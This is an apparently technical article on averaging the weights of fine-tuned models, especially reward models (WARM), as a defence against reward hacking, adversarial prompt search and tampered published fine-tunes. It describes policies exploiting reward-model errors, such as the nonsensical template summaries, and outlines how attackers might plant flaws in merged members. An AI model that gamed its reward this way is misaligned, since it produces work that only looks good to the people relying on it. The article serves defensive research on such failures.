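# Averaging the weights of fine-tuned language models as a defence against adversarial optimization

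## What is averaged, and what kinds of optimizer it faces

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one. A developer fine-tunes several copies of a pretrained model separately, training each one further on a narrower task, and then takes the mean of their weights, parameter by parameter. The averaged model, which researchers often call a model soup, is no larger than any of the copies. Most developers use the method to improve accuracy, but it might also work as a defence if an optimizer working against the averaged model finds fewer weaknesses to exploit than it would in one ordinary fine-tune. The optimizer may be a language model in training, a procedure that picks the best of many outputs, or a search for prompts that make the model misbehave.

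A summarization experiment at OpenAI shows the kind of weakness at issue. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and used the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores summaries. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second language model, the policy, to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They trained a range of policies, under light to heavy optimization, against an early version of the reward model. Light optimization produced summaries that the labellers liked better. Under heavier optimization, the labellers' approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

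Nearly all the published samples from one of the heavily optimized policies follow the same template: somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, followed by three question marks, a clause about "negatively effecting" some part of life, and a misspelt plea for help. Posts about a broken fridge and about learning gymnastics get almost the same summary, though the gist of each is still there. The reward model was trained on a fairly narrow range of summaries and scored this style highly. This is reward hacking, or overoptimization, in which the policy gains reward-model score by exploiting the reward model's errors while true quality stalls or falls. Averaging the scores of several reward models might have lowered the template's score, or the policy might have found a different template.

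### Weight averaging and prediction ensembles

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the pretrained model and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ for the weights of $M$ models fine-tuned from it. These models are the members of the average, which is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i .$$

The members usually differ in small ways, such as the order of the training data, the learning rate or the random seed. For an input $x$, the averaged model computes $f(x;\bar\theta)$ in one pass, while a prediction ensemble runs all the members and averages their outputs, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i f(x;\theta_i)$. Both need $M$ fine-tuning runs. At inference, the ensemble needs $M$ times the memory and computation of a single model, and the averaged model needs only as much as a single model. The difference matters for reward models because reinforcement learning runs the reward model on every output the policy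 produces.

A neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the members' weights generally gives a different output from averaging their outputs. The two outputs are close when the members' weights are close. In an expansion of each member's output around the average weights, the first-order terms are linear in $\theta_i - \bar\theta$. These differences sum to zero, so the two outputs differ only by terms of second order and higher. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), the first work to average reward models, uses this argument to treat the average as an approximation to an ensemble that takes less compute. However, the averaged model gives only one score, so it loses the spread of the members' scores, which can warn that an output is unlike anything in the training data.

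This form of the method comes from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights. On ImageNet, the standard image-classification test, the average of all 72 models scored 79.97%, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. On five test sets of less familiar images, it scored 51.45%, compared with 47.83% for the best single model. A greedy version, which adds a model to the average only if accuracy on held-out data does not drop, beat the best single model both on ImageNet and on the five other test sets.

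Nobody had optimized those images against the soup, so the result shows how it handles unfamiliar inputs, not hostile ones. Most current uses of weight averaging don't test it against an adversary either. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes three runs trained from one base checkpoint on about 6 billion tokens of high-quality text, with different shuffling seeds and learning rates, and then averaged with equal weight. The soup beat all three runs on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, which was the kind of gain the averaging was meant to produce.

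### Why the members need a common starting point

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks normally produces a network that doesn't work. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one that responds to negation and one that responds to sentence length. A second network can compute the same function with the units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks gives two identical units, each half negation and half length, so the result computes a different function. A network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each has $(n!)^L$ such orderings (Song and Zheng, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2026), and nothing makes two networks trained from scratch arrive at the same ordering. Fine-tuning from a common pretrained model avoids this problem because each unit roughly keeps the role it had after pretraining. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), weight averages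 of independently pretrained language models scored close to chance on benchmarks, while in continued pretraining the averages slightly outperformed ensembles.

Researchers describe the condition for successful averaging as linear mode connectivity. Two models have this property if the models on the straight line between them perform at least as well as the interpolation of the two models' own performance. Ramé and colleagues state it in terms of accuracy, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

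$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_2).$$

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured the error barrier between two trained networks, which is the highest error anywhere on the straight line between their weights minus the mean error at its two ends. They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights with different data orders. For all but the smallest network, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier nearly disappeared when the two copies shared the early part of training. The shared part had to be about 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small image network, and about 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

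Pretraining can supply this shared part. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two fine-tunes of one pretrained model, whether the task used photographs, sketches or chest X-rays. Networks trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they started from identical random weights. The distance between the two sets of weights explains part of this difference. Song and Zheng show that the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean loss of the two ends by at most $\frac{\kappa}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$, where $\kappa$ limits the curvature of the loss. On a clip-art task, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 178 between two fine-tunes and 822 between two networks trained from scratch. They also found that fine-tunes of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem for a defence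 that depends on the members making different ones.

Fine-tuning from the same model does not guarantee connectivity. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied text classifiers fine-tuned from the language model BERT that differed only in random seed. Some pairs had large barriers between them, and the models fell into clusters that matched how they solved the task. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster relied on word overlap and the other on syntactic shortcuts. High learning rates can also separate members, which is one reason Wortsman and colleagues preferred the greedy soup. In the experiments in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier between fine-tuned language models grew with longer training, but stayed moderate even for badly overfitted models. Those models used LoRA, which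 restricts fine-tuning to a low-rank change in the weights.

Shared pretraining is not strictly necessary if the networks are aligned before averaging, a step that plain averaging omits. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) align two networks by learning transformations that rearrange each one's internals without changing its function. This brought the barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters, but small barriers remained for models with billions.

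Stochastic weight averaging and the related moving average combine successive checkpoints from a single training run, rather than separate fine-tunes. This requires only one run, but the checkpoints resemble each other more than separate fine-tunes do. When Ramé and colleagues tried it for reward models, it was less accurate than averaging separate runs. Some robustness experiments have used only this kind of average, so their results may not carry over to separate fine-tunes.

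### The optimizers

In a direct attack, the optimizer uses the deployed model's gradients or the scores it returns. In a transfer attack, the optimizer works on a substitute model, and the attacker then uses the result on the deployed one. If a prompt optimized against one member fails on the averaged model, this shows that the two models differ, but an attacker who optimizes against the averaged model directly may still succeed just as easily.

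The simplest optimizer is best-of-N selection, which generates N outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It uses only N scores per prompt and never changes the weights of the model that generates the outputs. Reinforcement learning also needs only scores, but it updates the policy thousands of times, and each update builds on the previous ones. The policy can therefore reach outputs that the starting model would almost never have produced, such as the template summaries. Both methods are direct attacks on the reward model, whether or not anyone intends an attack.

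The usual measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ is the KL divergence between their output distributions, which is the average of $\log\,[\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)]$ over the policy's own outputs. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log-ratio from the reward to keep the policy close to its start, and their template summaries came from a policy that had reached a divergence of 250. For best-of-N, the standard formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ gives about 6 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. These figures are not directly comparable with the 250. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimizers. An averaged and a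 single reward model can fairly be compared at equal divergence only under the same optimizer.

Experimenters also need a measure of true quality, but asking people to judge every checkpoint is too expensive. They instead use a control reward, the score of a separate and usually larger reward model that nobody optimizes against. Gao and colleagues, who call it the gold reward, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimized against those. The gold reward followed $d(a - b\,d)$ under best-of-N and $d(a - b\log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each case. Under best-of-N, it peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. If averaging protects a reward model, $b$ should be smaller, which for a given $a$ makes the peak later and higher.

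In that set-up the gold model is right by definition, because it supplied the labels. If the control model is just another reward model trained on similar data, it can share the errors of the one under attack, and its scores can then fail to reveal the hacking.

The amount of preference data also limits the achievable gain in gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that this gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proved an upper bound of this form for a simplified model in which the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The bound holds however the comparisons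 are used, so in that model, averaging several reward models fitted to the same comparisons could bring a policy closer to the bound but not past it.

In a search over inputs, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for an input on which it fails, such as an image with slightly altered pixels or a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it should refuse. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, and one who can only query the model can use its outputs and perhaps its scores. Both can attack the model directly. An attacker with neither kind of access must develop the input on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. Averaged models are somewhat exposed to such transfer attacks because unusually close substitutes are often available: the pretrained model they come from is often public, and sometimes the fine-tuned models that were averaged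 are too.

The established defence against such inputs is adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs that someone has optimized to make it fail. Formally, one minimizes the worst-case loss,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x}\ \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big],$$

where the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Averaging involves no attack at any stage, which makes it cheaper and gives less reason to expect it to work on hostile inputs. Linear mode connectivity does not fill the gap, since it concerns performance on ordinary test data. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Deep Model Fusion*, note that ordinary low-loss paths between networks do not withstand the various kinds of adversarial attack, and they describe a variant that builds adversarial training into the search for the path.

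The last kind of optimizer acts before the weights are averaged. Developers sometimes merge fine-tunes that other people have published, and an attacker can publish one with a hidden flaw. This attacker controls every weight of one member and usually knows the pretrained model, but may never see the other members or the finished average. A change of $\Delta$ in the tampered member moves an equal-weight average of $M$ members by $\Delta/M$. Unless the attacker knows the other members, they have to optimize against the tampered member alone, or against a trial merge with substitutes for the rest, and rely on the result transferring to the real merge. A developer who deploys a single fine-tune made in-house is not exposed to this attack, so here merging creates the risk.

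## Which errors averaging should remove in theory, and which it should leave

In theory, averaging should weaken errors that appear in only some of the averaged models, but leave errors shared by all or most of them at nearly full strength. A run-specific error might arise because one run overfitted a few mislabelled comparisons, and a shared error might come from the same pretraining or preference data. An optimizer needs only one error it can exploit, so the value of averaging as a defence depends largely on how many errors the models share.

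### Averaged weights as an approximate ensemble

Averaging the outputs of several models dilutes a mistake that only one of them makes. If a network with averaged weights gives nearly the same output as the ensemble, it should dilute such mistakes too. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, worked out when the two outputs nearly match for checkpoints from a single training run, and the same derivation applies to separate fine-tunes.

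Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one output of the network, such as a reward score, and assume that it is twice differentiable in the weights. Write $\delta_i = \theta_i - \bar\theta$ for the step from the average weights to member $i$, and $H(x)$ for the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Once the first-order terms of the Taylor expansion have cancelled, what remains is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} f(x;\theta_i) - f(x;\bar\theta) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i} \delta_i^\top H(x)\,\delta_i + \dots$$

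The left-hand side is the gap between the ensemble and the averaged model. It shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the members, while the difference between two members shrinks only in proportion to that distance. For two members separated by $d$, the leading term of the gap is $d^\top H(x)\,d/8$.

Izmailov and colleagues measured the gap between the averaged model and the ensemble on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The class probabilities of the two differed by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.126 for successive checkpoints. The two gave the same label to 95.26% of the images, whereas successive checkpoints agreed on at most 87.33%. The approximation was therefore useful but not especially tight, even for checkpoints chosen to lie close together. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) covers a more favourable case, in which the gradients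 have stopped changing before two runs separate. The second-order terms then drop out as well, and the gap is of third order or higher.

For two members, Wortsman and colleagues approximated the averaged model's loss minus the ensemble's loss as the sum of two terms. One favours the averaged model when the loss curves upwards along the line between the members, and the other always favours the ensemble, by an amount that grows with the difference between the members' outputs. The formula closely tracked the measured differences once they excluded the highest learning rate, which moved the models far from their pretrained weights. Ensembling 20 models that differed only in random seed improved calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but averaging their weights did not have the same effect.

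The approximation also shows which errors should survive. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used it to break down the expected squared error of an averaged model on unfamiliar data:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

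The bias is the error of the mean prediction over all the runs the training procedure could have produced. The variance measures how far one run scatters around that mean, and the covariance measures how far two runs scatter in the same direction. The last term is the Taylor remainder, where $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance from the average to the farthest member. Averaging divides the variance by $M$ and leaves the bias unchanged. An error that every run makes is pure bias, which is why averaging failed on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads in testing.

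The formula also implies two conflicting requirements for the members. They should make different predictions, which lowers the covariance, but stay close in weight space, which keeps the remainder small. In practice, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues relaxed the second requirement to linear mode connectivity and found that the averaged model still behaved much like the ensemble.

All this evidence comes from inputs that nobody had optimized against the averaged model. The remainder depends on the input through $H(x)$, so it can be small on ordinary test data and large elsewhere. An optimizer working against an averaged reward model may move towards outputs where the remainder is large, and could find one that the averaged model overrates although no member does. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. In the closest check, reported in *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues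 found that averaged and ensembled reward models had similar accuracy on 92,000 pairs of unfamiliar summaries. But accuracy depends only on which summary in a pair scores higher, so it can miss a large error on a rare output.

### Features that few runs learn

If the averaged model only imitated an ensemble, its one advantage would be lower cost. Ramé and colleagues argue in *WARM* that it should also be better than an ensemble at suppressing what only a few runs learn. They adapt a toy model from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. It rests on these assumptions:

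- The label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The input has $F$ parts, and part $x^j$ equals $y z^j$ plus a little Gaussian noise, where the fixed vector $z^j$ represents feature $j$. In this data every feature agrees with the label.
- The vectors $z^j$ of different features are orthogonal.
- The model has two layers. The first consists of switches $f^j$, each 0 or 1, that select the features the model uses and add them up. The second is a vector $\omega$ that turns the sum into a score.
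- Each run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the other runs.
- Training data is unlimited, so the second layer reaches its best fit, $\omega = \sum_j f^j z^j$.
- The number of members $M$ goes to infinity.

The model also assumes that feature $j$ has the same position in every member, which in practice requires shared pretraining, and that all members' weights have the same scale.

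For a single run, orthogonality removes the products of different features, and the square of a switch equals the switch itself. The score is therefore

$$r(x) = \Big(\sum_j f^j z^j\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_k f^k x^k\Big) \approx y\sum_j f^j\,|z^j|^2 .$$

An ensemble takes the mean of these scores, and the mean of $f^j$ over many runs tends to $p_j$. Weight averaging takes the mean of each layer first and multiplies afterwards. Each layer then contributes its own factor of $p_j$:

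$$r_{\text{ensemble}}(x) \to y\sum_j p_j\,|z^j|^2, \qquad r_{\text{averaged}}(x) \to y\sum_j p_j^2\,|z^j|^2 .$$

Suppose 90% of runs learn a sound feature, such as whether a summary covers the main point of a post. Suppose also that 10% learn to reward some stock phrase, a run-specific flaw, and 90% learn to reward length itself, a shared flaw. With $|z^j| = 1$ for all three, the weights are as follows.

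| Feature | Share of runs that learn it | Weight in the ensemble | Weight in the averaged model | Averaged weight relative to the sound feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound feature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Run-specific flaw | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Shared flaw | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

Averaging reduces the run-specific flaw from 0.1 to 0.01. The shared flaw stays as large relative to the sound feature as it was before averaging, and an optimizer that lengthens its summaries gains as much as it would against a single model.

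This result is compatible with the Taylor argument. The ensemble and the averaged model differ by $p_j - p_j^2 = p_j(1-p_j)$, which is the variance of the switch across runs and so measures how far apart the members are. This difference is the second-order remainder in the toy model. It always lowers a feature's weight, whereas the remainder in a real network can have either sign.

The suppression is weaker with few members. If $k$ of $M$ members have learned a feature, its weight is $k/M$ in the ensemble and $(k/M)^2$ in the averaged model. The expected weight in the averaged model is $p^2 + p(1-p)/M$, so with six members the run-specific flaw has an expected weight of 0.025, not 0.01. An optimizer that can strengthen the flawed feature without limit can still exploit even a small weight, although it has to strengthen the feature much more.

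The rule applies equally to sound and flawed features. If only half the runs learn some sound feature, the shared flaw outweighs it by 0.9 to 0.5 in an ensemble and by 0.81 to 0.25 in the averaged model. Weight averaging then makes the flaw more prominent relative to the sound feature.

The original analysis by Lin and colleagues covers two members and three classes. It separates invariant features, which always predict the label, from spurious ones, whose link with the label can break on new data. A feature that both members learned gets twice the weight of an unshared one in the ensemble, and four times the weight in the averaged model. Accuracy on new data rises with a ratio of invariant to spurious signal. Suppose the spurious features have become pure noise and each member uses the same number of each type. If the members share all their invariant features and no spurious ones, the formulas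 give the averaged model a ratio about 2.8 times that of a single member, against 1.4 times for the ensemble. If they share only the spurious features, the ensemble is no better than a single member and the averaged model has half a single member's ratio.

Lin and colleagues also tested output ensembles on images of digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit in training. When 80% of the links between patches and digits failed at test time, two networks scored 48.57% and 49.26%, and their ensemble scored 55.25%. In a version with a single colour feature, both networks learned that feature and the ensemble gained little.

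The assumption of equal scale can also fail. If one member's weights in both layers are larger by a factor $\lambda$, a feature only that member learned gets $\lambda^2$ times the weight it otherwise would. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning made CLIP overconfident on unfamiliar images. On one difficult test set, its accuracy was 0.37 and its average confidence was above 0.7. A run-specific flaw in an overconfident member may therefore survive averaging better than the simple formula implies.

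Ramé and colleagues note that a network with $L$ layers would give $p^L$ in place of $p^2$. This is hard to take literally. With 40 layers, a feature that 90% of runs learn would have only about a ninth of the weight of one that 95% learn, and a real averaged model would probably perform badly if such small differences mattered so much. The toy model is more credible about the direction of the effect than about its size. Their experiment with deliberately swapped preference labels is consistent with the predicted direction.

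### How much a search can inflate an averaged score

The toy model gives the weight of each flaw but not how much damage an optimizer can do by exploiting it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) addresses this for best-of-N selection, where $K$ is the number of candidates. In its setup, $J$ reward models score responses to one prompt. After calibration to a common scale, each score is the response's true quality plus an error. The errors have mean zero over the candidates, variance $\sigma^2$ and average pairwise correlation $\rho$. A constant offset for the whole prompt does not affect which candidate wins, so the calculations here set it to zero.

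The mean of the $J$ errors has a variance made up of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, all divided by $J^2$:

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

As $J$ grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, so adding reward models cannot reduce the variance below $\rho\sigma^2$ if the correlation stays the same. The panel reduces variance as much as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent reward models would. For six members, that is 3 at $\rho = 0.2$ and 1.2 at $\rho = 0.8$.

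Selection makes the remaining error worse, since the candidate with the highest score is likely to be one whose error is large and positive. Let $z_k$ be the mean error on candidate $k$, and assume that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k} \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

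The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. So on average, the winning score exceeds the true quality of the response by at most this amount.

With $\sigma = 1$ and $K = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 3.72 for one reward model. For six, it is 2.15 at a correlation of 0.2 and 3.39 at 0.8. At 0.8, adding reward models without limit would lower it only to 3.32. An optimizer could cancel the benefit of using six reward models by searching more candidates. Bringing the bound back to 3.72 would take a billion candidates at a correlation of 0.2 and about 4,000 at 0.8.

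These figures are upper limits, and the bound has the right order of growth when the errors are independent and normally distributed. In simulations with normal errors, Afrin and Shihab found that the selected response's average overrating was at most 56% of its bound. They also tested five real reward models and graders on school mathematics problems, with up to 32 candidate answers per problem. Using the mean of all five instead of one reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), but raised the share of chosen answers that were correct by only 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8). The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, which left little room for improvement in quality.

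The theorem is about averaged scores and applies to averaged weights only through the Taylor approximation, whose remainder must be added to the bound. If the averaged model's score differs from the mean score by at most $\varepsilon$ on all $K$ candidates, the bound becomes $\sqrt{2v\log K} + \varepsilon$. A wider search can also find candidates where the two scores differ more, which increases $\varepsilon$. The decomposition by Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues contains a variance formula of the same form for averaged weights, but it describes expected error on a fixed test distribution and does not account for search.

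The theorem fits reinforcement learning less well than it fits best-of-N. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, provided the errors still have a mean of zero and the same tail limit given everything the search has already seen. A policy that has found a flaw and produces more outputs that exploit it violates this condition. Afrin and Shihab state that the guarantee does not cover policy training in which calibration fails in this way.

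### What disagreement between members can reveal

A developer who keeps the members as well as the averaged model can still compare the members' scores. A large spread in the scores for an output suggests that at least some members are wrong about it. A small spread does not show that the score is right, because an error the members share does not widen the spread.

Afrin and Shihab prove this with a substitution. They take any function $h$ of the response with mean zero over the candidates, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every reward model's error. This changes the size of the shared error but leaves all the scores, and every statistic computed from them, the same. For example, if every member gives a summary 8 points, the summary may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all the members may overrate it by 3. No calculation on the members' scores can distinguish these cases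 without outside evidence, such as human judgement or an exact check of the answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

The expected disagreement, defined as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$ when all members have the same offset for the prompt. Expected disagreement and the variance of the mean error add up to $\sigma^2$. In the six-member example, disagreement is 0.67 and the variance of the mean error is 0.33 at a correlation of 0.2, compared with 0.17 and 0.83 at a correlation of 0.8. Of two panels whose members are equally accurate, the one whose members' scores differ less is therefore easier to exploit. A penalty on disagreement would steer a policy away from run-specific errors, but would do little about a template that all members score highly.

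If a control reward contains independent noise of variance $\tau^2$, measuring the members' errors against it adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance, just as a shared error would. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. They used another learned model as the reference, and its noise may have lowered the estimate. Two outside measures with independent errors would remove this distortion. It is hard to find two language models with independent errors, so an exact verifier paired with a held-out model is a better choice. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models as outside measures on open-ended prompts, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.21.

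### Whether averaging smooths the reward

Ramé and colleagues also claim that the scores of averaged reward models change less when the input changes slightly. In their view, a model that relies less on run-specific features should be less sensitive to small perturbations, including adversarial ones. They add that a smoother reward makes reinforcement learning more stable, because sharp jumps in reward are hard for a policy to learn from. They cite earlier research to support the link between smoothness and stability, but they argue that the averaged model is smoother rather than measuring its smoothness.

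A theorem in *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) comes close to supporting the claim. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a model's output to the change in its input. By the triangle inequality, an ensemble's Lipschitz constant is at most the weighted mean of its members' constants, and it can equal that mean if the members' steepest slopes coincide.

The theorem does not carry over to averaged weights. For example, suppose a network with one input and one hidden unit computes $f(x) = a\,b\,x$. One member has weights $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and another has $a = 0$, $b = 2$. Both output zero for every input, so they and their ensemble are completely flat. The averaged network has $a = b = 1$ and computes $f(x) = x$, which is steeper than either member. Fine-tunes of one model are normally much more alike than these two, but the example rules out a general guarantee.

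To work as a defence, averaging has to lower the score's slope along flawed features relative to its slope along sound ones. Flattening the whole score is not enough, because dividing any reward model's scores by ten makes them ten times flatter and best-of-N still chooses the same output. In the toy model of features, averaging lowers every coefficient, including those of sound features, which flattens the score. The slope along flawed features should fall relative to the slope along sound ones when the flaws are run-specific, but not when they are shared.

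A direct test would edit summaries slightly without affecting their quality, put the scores from an averaged reward model and its members on the same scale, and compare how much each model's scores change. No such test seems to have been published. The closest measurement is in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which is about how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts. Its method uses two weight-merging techniques to merge gradients rather than finished models. In two small, fully fine-tuned models, this roughly halved the variation in results when the same example appeared in different templates. It did not give the best results on the worst templates, and its advantage disappeared in two larger models trained with LoRA.

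Another kind of smoothness is how slowly a network's error rises as its weights change. Izmailov and colleagues moved the weights of an averaged network and an ordinary one in ten random directions, and the averaged network's test error rose more slowly. This flatness helps a network tolerate small changes to its weights, but an attacker who alters a prompt or a summary doesn't change the weights. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues doubt that flatness even explains averaging's gains on unfamiliar images, since averaging beat a training method that optimizes flatness directly.

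### What merging forgets

A rule that gives little weight to what only a few runs learn should also remove some correct knowledge. In *Less is More*, Horoi, Belilovsky and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate CLIP model on each of eight image-classification tasks and merged them. They then looked for training examples that the individual models classified correctly and the merged model got wrong.

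They measured an example's difficulty as the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label after 32 training steps, averaged over ten seeds. The hardest 30% of examples made up more than half of those forgotten under each of three merging methods, so a hard example was at least 2.3 times as likely to be forgotten as an easier one. Their explanation is that memorizing an unusual or mislabelled example changes one model's weights in a way the other models don't share, and merging removes such changes. This resembles the $p^2$ rule, under which a feature survives merging better the more consistently the models learn it.

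Some of what a model loses in merging is only noise, and losing it should help. But when Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of examples before fine-tuning, the merged models were less accurate in every case, and removing more examples lowered accuracy further. The hard examples evidently contained useful information as well as errors.

The models in that study had learned different tasks, so they were more likely to conflict than reward models trained on one set of preferences. If all members see the same hard example, they may learn it in a similar way, and averaging could then preserve what they learned. The effect of longer training also varied with the method. For fully fine-tuned image models, plain averaging gave its best accuracy, 65.9%, after the longest training, while three more elaborate merging methods did better with an eighth as many steps. With LoRA,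 the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 65.4% at 128 steps to 60.3% at 2,048.

If a similar loss occurs in averaged reward models, it could create weaknesses as well as remove them. Suppose only one run in ten learns to penalize a fluent summary that reverses the meaning of the post. In the toy model, this penalty shrinks from 0.1 in the ensemble to 0.01 in the averaged model, just as a run-specific flaw does. An optimizer would then lose less reward for producing such summaries than it would under the ensemble or the one run that learned the penalty.

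## The first experiments with averaged reward models

In January 2024, Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first experiments that optimized a policy against an averaged reward model. They called the method WARM, short for weight averaged reward models. Policies trained against an average of six reward models reached a higher control reward than policies trained against a single one, and the control reward took longer to collapse. The task was summarizing Reddit posts, on which Stiennon and colleagues had earlier seen a policy settle on a nonsensical template.

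### Training the members

The team fine-tuned a pretrained language model for 12,000 steps on the better summary from each pair in the preference data. They added a final layer that outputs one number, the reward. At first they trained only this layer, which is called linear probing, and gave every member the same copy of it. Linear probing keeps the network's other weights from changing much when full training begins, which makes the members easier to average. In slides about the work, Ramé and colleagues report that weight averaging consistently matched or beat ensembling, except when they skipped linear probing.

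Each member then trained for 10,000 steps on the same preference data. For a post $x$ with a preferred summary $y^+$ and a rejected summary $y^-$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred summary's score rises above the other's.

The team trained each member on the data in a different order. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, $4 \times 10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ and a dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training) of 0.05 or 0.1. They kept these ranges narrow to preserve linear mode connectivity.

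The members also started from different checkpoints of the summarization model, taken after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of fine-tuning. The team named this variation Baklava because the training paths form a diamond, spreading out from one pretrained model and meeting again in the average. It relaxes the usual recipe for a model soup, since the members share their pretraining but not their exact starting weights. It requires no extra training, because the earlier checkpoints already exist. But a checkpoint from too early in the fine-tuning makes a much less accurate reward model.

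The final step averages the members' weights, with each member counting equally. The team trained ten members, ranked them by accuracy on unfamiliar summaries, and averaged the best $M$. Adding members in this order gave better accuracy than adding them at random or from the worst upwards. The ranking requires labelled examples that resemble what the policy will later write, which a developer may not have. It also makes the comparison with a single reward model a stricter test of averaging, since the main single model was the best of ten.

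### Models and labels

All the reward models, policies and judges came from PaLM, a family of Google language models. The slides give approximate sizes.

| Role | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models under attack | PaLM-XXS | 1 billion |
| Policy | PaLM-XS | 8 billion |
| Control reward model | PaLM-XS | 8 billion |
| Labeller of the preference data, and judge of finished summaries | PaLM-L | 340 billion |

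The data covered 123,000 posts, with summaries written by variants of GPT-3. The preference labels came from PaLM-L instead of people. The model reasoned about each pair of summaries before choosing one, and was given each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first or second summary.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had developed this labelling procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and compared its labels with human preferences. The labels matched 78.0% of the time on pairs where the human labeller was confident. Human labellers agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. The figures are not quite comparable, because confident pairs are probably easier, but they suggest that the AI labels agree with human preferences about as often as another person's would.

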